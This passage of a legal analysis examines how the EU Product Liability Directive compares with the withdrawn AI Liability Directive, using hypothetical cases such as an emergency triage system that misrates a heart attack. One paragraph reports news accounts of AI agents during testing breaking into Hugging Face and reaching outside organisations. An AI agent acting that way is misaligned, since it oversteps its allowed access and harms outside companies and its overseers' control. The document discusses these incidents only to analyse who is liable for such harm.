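The first row may exaggerate the contrast. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the division between a fault-based AILD and a "supposedly strict" PLD fictional. He wanted to replace both proposals with a single regulation that would impose "truly strict" liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Only rebuttable presumptions would apply to systems that unavoidably harm some people by ranking and rejecting them, such as credit scoring.

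His view has considerable merit when the complaint is about design. Complaints about AI usually will be, because copies of the same software normally share the same flaws. To decide whether a diagnostic model that misses one tumour in twenty is defective, a court has to ask how well such a model should perform, and it would ask much the same in a negligence claim. The evidence overlaps too, since a breach of the AI Act's accuracy rule could have established fault under the AILD and can trigger the presumption of defect under the PLD.

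The distinction still matters in some cases. Suppose a provider tests an update carefully, but an undetected installation error corrupts one clinic's copy and a patient is hurt. If nobody was careless, the patient can still succeed under the PLD but not in negligence. An importer is also liable for defects in a foreign system it did not help design, and the development risk defence is harder to prove than reasonable care. "Fictional" is therefore too strong for the PLD as a whole, though it describes the typical dispute over an AI system's design fairly well.

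### A heart attack rated as non-urgent

Suppose a company launches a triage system for emergency calls in 2028, after the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to such systems. A man calls with nausea and pain in his jaw. The system rates the call as non-urgent and places it in the queue without human review, and the ambulance takes 80 minutes instead of ten. He is having a heart attack and survives with permanent heart damage.

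**The system was not accurate enough.** The man sues the provider under the PLD and obtains test results showing that the system misses 30 in 100 heart attacks without chest pain. An expert testifies that an adequate system would miss ten. The court finds a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirement and presumes the system defective. Heart damage from late treatment is a harm that an inaccurate triage system typically causes, so under Article 10(3) the court should also presume that the defect caused it. The provider could rebut this with medical evidence that the damage was complete before the man called, or with records showing that no ambulance was free for 80 minutes.

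Without that presumption, he would struggle to prove causation, because even an adequate system might have missed his heart attack. If an adequate system would have caught 20 of the 30 heart attacks that this one misses, there is a two in three chance that the inaccuracy changed his rating. That may not convince a German judge, but it should count as likely under Article 10(4). He would still need medical evidence that the delay probably caused the damage. If the system missed only 12 in 100, the chance would fall to one in six, which is too low for Article 10(4). Article 10(3) could still help him, because it does not require the link to be likely in the individual case, although the provider would use the same figures in rebuttal.

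Under the AILD, the accuracy breach would have counted as fault, and the court could have presumed that it led to the wrong rating. The AILD offered no presumption that the wrong rating led to the heart damage, so the man would still have had to prove that. In practice, he would have needed a cardiologist to show that an ambulance after ten minutes would have prevented the damage.

On the other hand, the AILD would have helped him sue the ambulance service, which is not liable under the PLD. It would have helped, for example, if the service had switched off a human review that the instructions required. But if a dispatcher had seen the rating and decided for herself to send the ambulance later, recital 15 would have taken the case outside the AILD. The PLD would still apply, and under Article 13(1) a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability as long as the defect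 was also a cause of the damage.

Now suppose the man cannot show that the system was inaccurate, and can prove only that it lacks the logging function that the AI Act requires. The court may well presume the system defective for that breach. But the missing logs did not delay the ambulance, because the system would have given the same rating even with logging.

Whether Article 10(3) helps him depends on what "the defect in question" is. If it is the missing logging function, the presumption fails, because heart damage is not a typical result of missing records. He would then lose unless he could prove a different defect. If the missing function is only a reason to presume that the system was unsafe, the defect is its unsafe handling of calls, and late treatment is a typical result. The provider would then have to prove that the system was safe or that it did not cause the harm.

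One argument for presuming a wider defect from the missing logs is that the logging example in recital 46 would otherwise achieve very little. The recital also describes a presumption as a way to infer a defect from "another fact", which implies that the breach and the defect are different things. But the provider has a serious objection, because Article 10(3) requires a particular defect with which the court can compare the damage, and the claimant has identified none. With the presumption, the provider might have to pay for a heart attack that even the best system would have missed. Until the Court of Justice rules, a court could reasonably decide either way.

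The man could also rely on Article 10(4). Without logs, he can argue that it is excessively difficult to find out why the system rated his call as it did. He must still show that the system's ratings are likely defective and that the defect likely caused his injury. One missed heart attack is weak evidence of a defect, because no triage system catches them all. A recording of him describing textbook symptoms would help, as would other missed emergencies in the provider's complaint files, which he could request under Article 9.

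Under the AILD, the missing logs alone would clearly not have raised the presumption. Logging was not among the breaches listed in Article 4(2), and a missing log could not have influenced the rating anyway. The court also could not have penalised the provider for failing to disclose logs that never existed. The man would have had to prove another breach, such as inadequate accuracy. The missing logs would have helped him only then, by making it harder for the provider to argue that he had enough evidence to prove his case without the presumption.

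## Whether product liability fills the gap left by the withdrawal

Of the Commission's two proposals of 2022, only the PLD became law, and politicians disagree about how much the loss of the AILD matters.

### How the proposal died

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Most of the resistance came from national governments in the Council. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes France as leading the opposition. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable rules on early disclosure of evidence, and Czechia objected that no court cases showed a need for the law.

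Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were divided too. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file, defended the proposal in January 2025 because the member states had 27 different liability laws. But Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss was ready to drop it if it added no value. In April he and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei asked the Commission to revive an updated version. On 20 May the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The vote was only advisory because the legal affairs committee had the lead.

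The formal withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025. The legal affairs committee could have asked Parliament to challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, but on 3 December it decided not to, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The argument resumed on 22 October 2026, when Socialist and Green MEPs demanded new liability legislation in a plenary debate on global AI rules.

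### Five hard cases

How large the gap is depends on who suffers what kind of harm, and who caused it.

| Case | Does the PLD apply? | What decides it | Would the AILD have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool rejects an applicant | No | Article 6: discrimination alone is not recoverable damage | Yes, especially against the tool's provider |
| An AI agent loses a customer's money | Usually not | Article 6: no purely financial loss | Rarely |
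| A chatbot contributes to a diagnosed psychiatric illness | Probably | Article 6(1)(a), unless the exclusion of information applies | Little |
| A developer's agent harms a company during testing before release | No | Article 5: only natural persons can claim | Somewhat |
| A deployer misuses a sound system | Not against the deployer | Article 8: a mere user is not a liable business | Yes |

The rejected applicant already has fairly strong rights against the employer. Under EU equality law, once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault. The applicant's difficulty is getting evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's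 refusal to disclose any information can count against it. The AILD would have let the applicant request the tool's records from both the employer and the provider. It would also have made suing the provider easier, if national law allowed compensation for that kind of harm.

Whether someone can recover lost money under the PLD can depend on how they lost it. If an agent sends their savings to the wrong account, the loss is not a type of damage listed in Article 6. But if it deletes the only file containing the key to their private cryptocurrency, it has destroyed data, which is listed, and they can recover the resulting loss.

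The AILD would seldom have helped the customer in the first situation. According to the European Parliament's official summary, it would have covered only non-contractual claims, whereas a dispute with a bank is normally about a contract. The customer could have used it against the agent's developer, but German negligence law, unlike French law, generally does not compensate purely financial loss. The AILD's disclosure rules would not have applied either, because the AI Act does not normally treat such an agent as high-risk.

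For psychiatric illness, the PLD offers more than the AILD would have. Recital 21 requires medically certified harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment, so distress alone is not enough. The main obstacle is that the PLD excludes information. A claimant could try to avoid this exclusion by complaining about the system's behaviour instead of any particular statement, for example that it encouraged dependence for months or ignored signs of a crisis. A court may still reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault.

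Under the AILD, the same claimant would have had to prove the developer's fault, usually without help from the disclosure rules, because most chatbots are not high-risk. If the user had acted on the chatbot's advice, the developer could also have invoked the exclusion for AI that only advises. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) shows that the Parliament's liberal group was still asking that question in November. Article 7 of the PLD gives part of the answer by requiring courts to consider foreseeable use and the specific needs of the intended users. A provider that knows children use its chatbot could not simply rely on terms that limit it to adults.

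*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) mentions incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents reportedly reached outside organisations during testing. A company harmed in this way has no claim under the PLD.

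A private person whose files such an agent wiped would face a different obstacle under Article 11(1)(a), which exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The victim could argue that the test put the agent into service, but the definition requires a first use "in the Union in the course of a commercial activity". A developer running its tests in California would dispute both that the use was in the Union and that it was in the course of a commercial activity.

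The AILD covered corporate victims and did not require the system to be on sale. The company would still have had to prove fault, such as carelessness in isolating the agent from the internet. It would probably have had to prove this without the disclosure rules, although it would most need the developer's logs. Once it had proved fault, the court could have presumed that the carelessness led to the break-in if that link was excessively difficult to prove.

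The withdrawal causes the clearest loss in the last case. Suppose a hospital uses an automated insulin system on a children's ward although the instructions restrict it to adults, and a child falls into a coma. The parents could sue the manufacturer by arguing that a safe system would have refused to dose a patient of that weight. If the system is not defective, they can sue only the hospital, which the PLD does not cover. Under the AILD, ignoring the instructions would have counted as fault, the court could have presumed that this fault led to the wrong dose, and the parents could have obtained the hospital's logs. National law may already offer similar help. German medical law, for example, presumes an error by the hospital when a risk that it could fully control injures a patient.

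In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, gave further examples of gaps. He is right that the PLD does not cover damage to purely professional tools. He also mentions people who use generative AI to write apps privately. If such an app harms someone else, the PLD normally does not apply to its author, because nobody supplied the app commercially. But the PLD already addresses another of his examples, a failure to instruct users adequately, since Article 7(2)(a) makes instructions part of the assessment of a defect.

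### The case for leaving the law as it is

In the October debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that the AI Act and the PLD already cover certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The hard cases support this modest claim. The PLD covers the harms that people fear most from an unsafe product.

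Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who co-led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, went further and argued that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. The best argument for her position is that preventing harm is better than compensating for it, and that large fines give companies a reason to comply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, has also maintained that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

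Benifei answers that a fine punishes the company but pays the victim nothing. He is right, so the AI Act alone is not enough. The Act's high-risk duties also do not apply yet, partly because of the amendments Kokalari negotiated.

The internal market committee had a stronger argument when it called the AILD premature, because in May 2025 no court had applied the revised PLD and nobody could know which claims would still fail. ITPro reported that some in industry welcomed the withdrawal as a chance to tidy up a patchwork of AI rules. According to Lagodinsky, Virkkunen has also argued that more liability could stifle innovation and investment. But Nannini cites Viscusi and Moore (1993), who found that low to moderate liability costs encouraged product innovation, while very high costs could suppress it.

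### The case for new rules

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, a case where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Her example fits the PLD, which was due to apply within seven weeks of her speech, better than the AILD. Her other demand, a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, would fill a real gap.

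Benifei argues that victims will struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes decisions autonomously. The PLD eases that difficulty for claims about defects, but not for claims against deployers or claims of discrimination. He and Voss also complained about fairness between the institutions. According to Nannini, they recalled in their April letter that negotiators had removed safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would provide them. In October 2026, Voss still wanted liability requirements, this time as part of an international inspection regime modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

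Consumer groups were never enthusiastic about the draft AILD. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, complained in 2022 that the draft would leave consumers to prove fault in systems they could not understand. BEUC nevertheless wrote an open letter to the Commission when the Commission announced the withdrawal. These positions are compatible because a weak law can be better than none for people whom the PLD excludes.

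### National fault law as a fallback

Since the PLD leaves national fault law in place, each of the five claimants can still try to prove fault. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, by the private law scholar Mindy Duffourc, argues that national courts can adapt these rules to AI, and that harmonisation may work better if it builds on their experience. She also points out that the AILD never defined fault. When an opaque medical system harms a patient, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault, and a presumption about causation does not help with that.

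A breach of the AI Act could itself establish fault. In Germany, anyone who culpably breaks a law intended to protect others must compensate them, even for purely financial loss. The courts would have to decide which of the Act's duties protect individuals, much as they must under the breach presumption.

The diesel scandal set an encouraging precedent for claimants. German courts at first refused to treat EU vehicle approval rules as protecting car buyers' financial interests. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that these rules protect the individual buyer of a car with an illegal defeat device, and that member states must provide for compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers to claim 5% to 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had only been negligent. If the Court of Justice read the AI Act's rules on hiring tools in the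 same way, a rejected applicant could have a claim against the provider without any new directive. But the 2023 ruling came almost eight years after the scandal broke in 2015, and the AI Act's aims are broader and less tied to individual purchasers.

### What 27 regimes would cost

Under EU rules, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a claim. A company that sells or runs AI across the EU may therefore face 27 versions of fault-based liability.

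National courts can reach different results on much the same facts. After the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, patients sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality system. The Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* (2017) that national law governed the certifier's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim that year, while the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

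In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) expects national legislation to widen such differences. He points to Germany's 2021 law on automated driving and to an Italian AI bill. Italy has since enacted that bill, and the law authorises the government to write rules on the burden of proof in civil claims over AI. He warns that once national systems diverge, the EU may find it very hard to reconcile them.

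Critics of the withdrawal nevertheless overstate what the AILD would have changed. It would have set only minimum rules, so member states could have kept laws more favourable to claimants. A German court could still have refused compensation for a financial loss where a French court would have awarded it. Nannini also exaggerates the remaining divergence when he writes that the PLD harmonises the substance of liability but not the procedure, because Articles 9 and 10 set common rules on disclosure and presumptions for every claim under the PLD.

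Evidence that differences between national liability laws deter investment is thin. The European Commission's explanation of the AILD relied on a study by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that harmonisation would raise the value of the affected cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. The Commission put the gain to the AI market at roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion. These were forecasts made to support a proposal. The Commission also cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI, but had not yet, named liability as an external obstacle. The figure does not show whether they feared differences between national laws or having to pay for harm at all.

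Few of Nannini's many other numbers concern liability. For instance, he cites a study that found that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, cut EU companies' profits by 8.1%. That regulation is a single law for the whole EU, so its costs are poor evidence of what 27 different laws would cost. He acknowledges that it is too early to assess the withdrawal's long-term effects, and proposes comparing start-ups, investment and lawsuits across member states.

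These sources also do not measure whether differences between national laws deter victims from suing. Such differences may matter less to victims than to companies, since an injured person usually needs to know only one country's law. High costs and missing evidence are more plausible deterrents, and a uniform law would reduce them only if it also favoured claimants.

### What a replacement would have to cover

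Both studies that the Parliament commissioned favour going beyond the AI Liability Directive (AILD). The European Commission updated its proposal for the directive in July 2024 to match the final AI Act. That September, the Parliament's research service published an impact study by Philipp Hacker, who had already argued for a single regulation in 2023. He recommended extending the AILD to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software. He also recommended combining fault-based with strict liability, and eventually replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability.

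Bertolini was harsher about the AILD and ranked keeping it unchanged below withdrawing it. He argued that claimants would gain little from its narrow presumption, that courts would fall back on familiar national rules, and that keeping it would obstruct a better law. He also judged the PLD insufficient, because liability under it still depends on a defect. He preferred strict liability for high-risk systems, which would make disclosure and presumptions largely unnecessary. A single operator, the business that controls the system and profits from it, would pay the victim and then recover the money from others responsible.

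This would work well in the insulin case, because the parents could claim from one operator without proving either a defect or the hospital's carelessness. The hiring tool is also high-risk, so the applicant would benefit if the new law compensated discrimination. But a regime limited to high-risk systems would not normally cover the customer's financial agent, the chatbot or the agent that escaped during testing. Hacker's extension to general-purpose AI could cover all three, though the developer in the testing case would again avoid liability unless the law also applied to systems not yet on the market.
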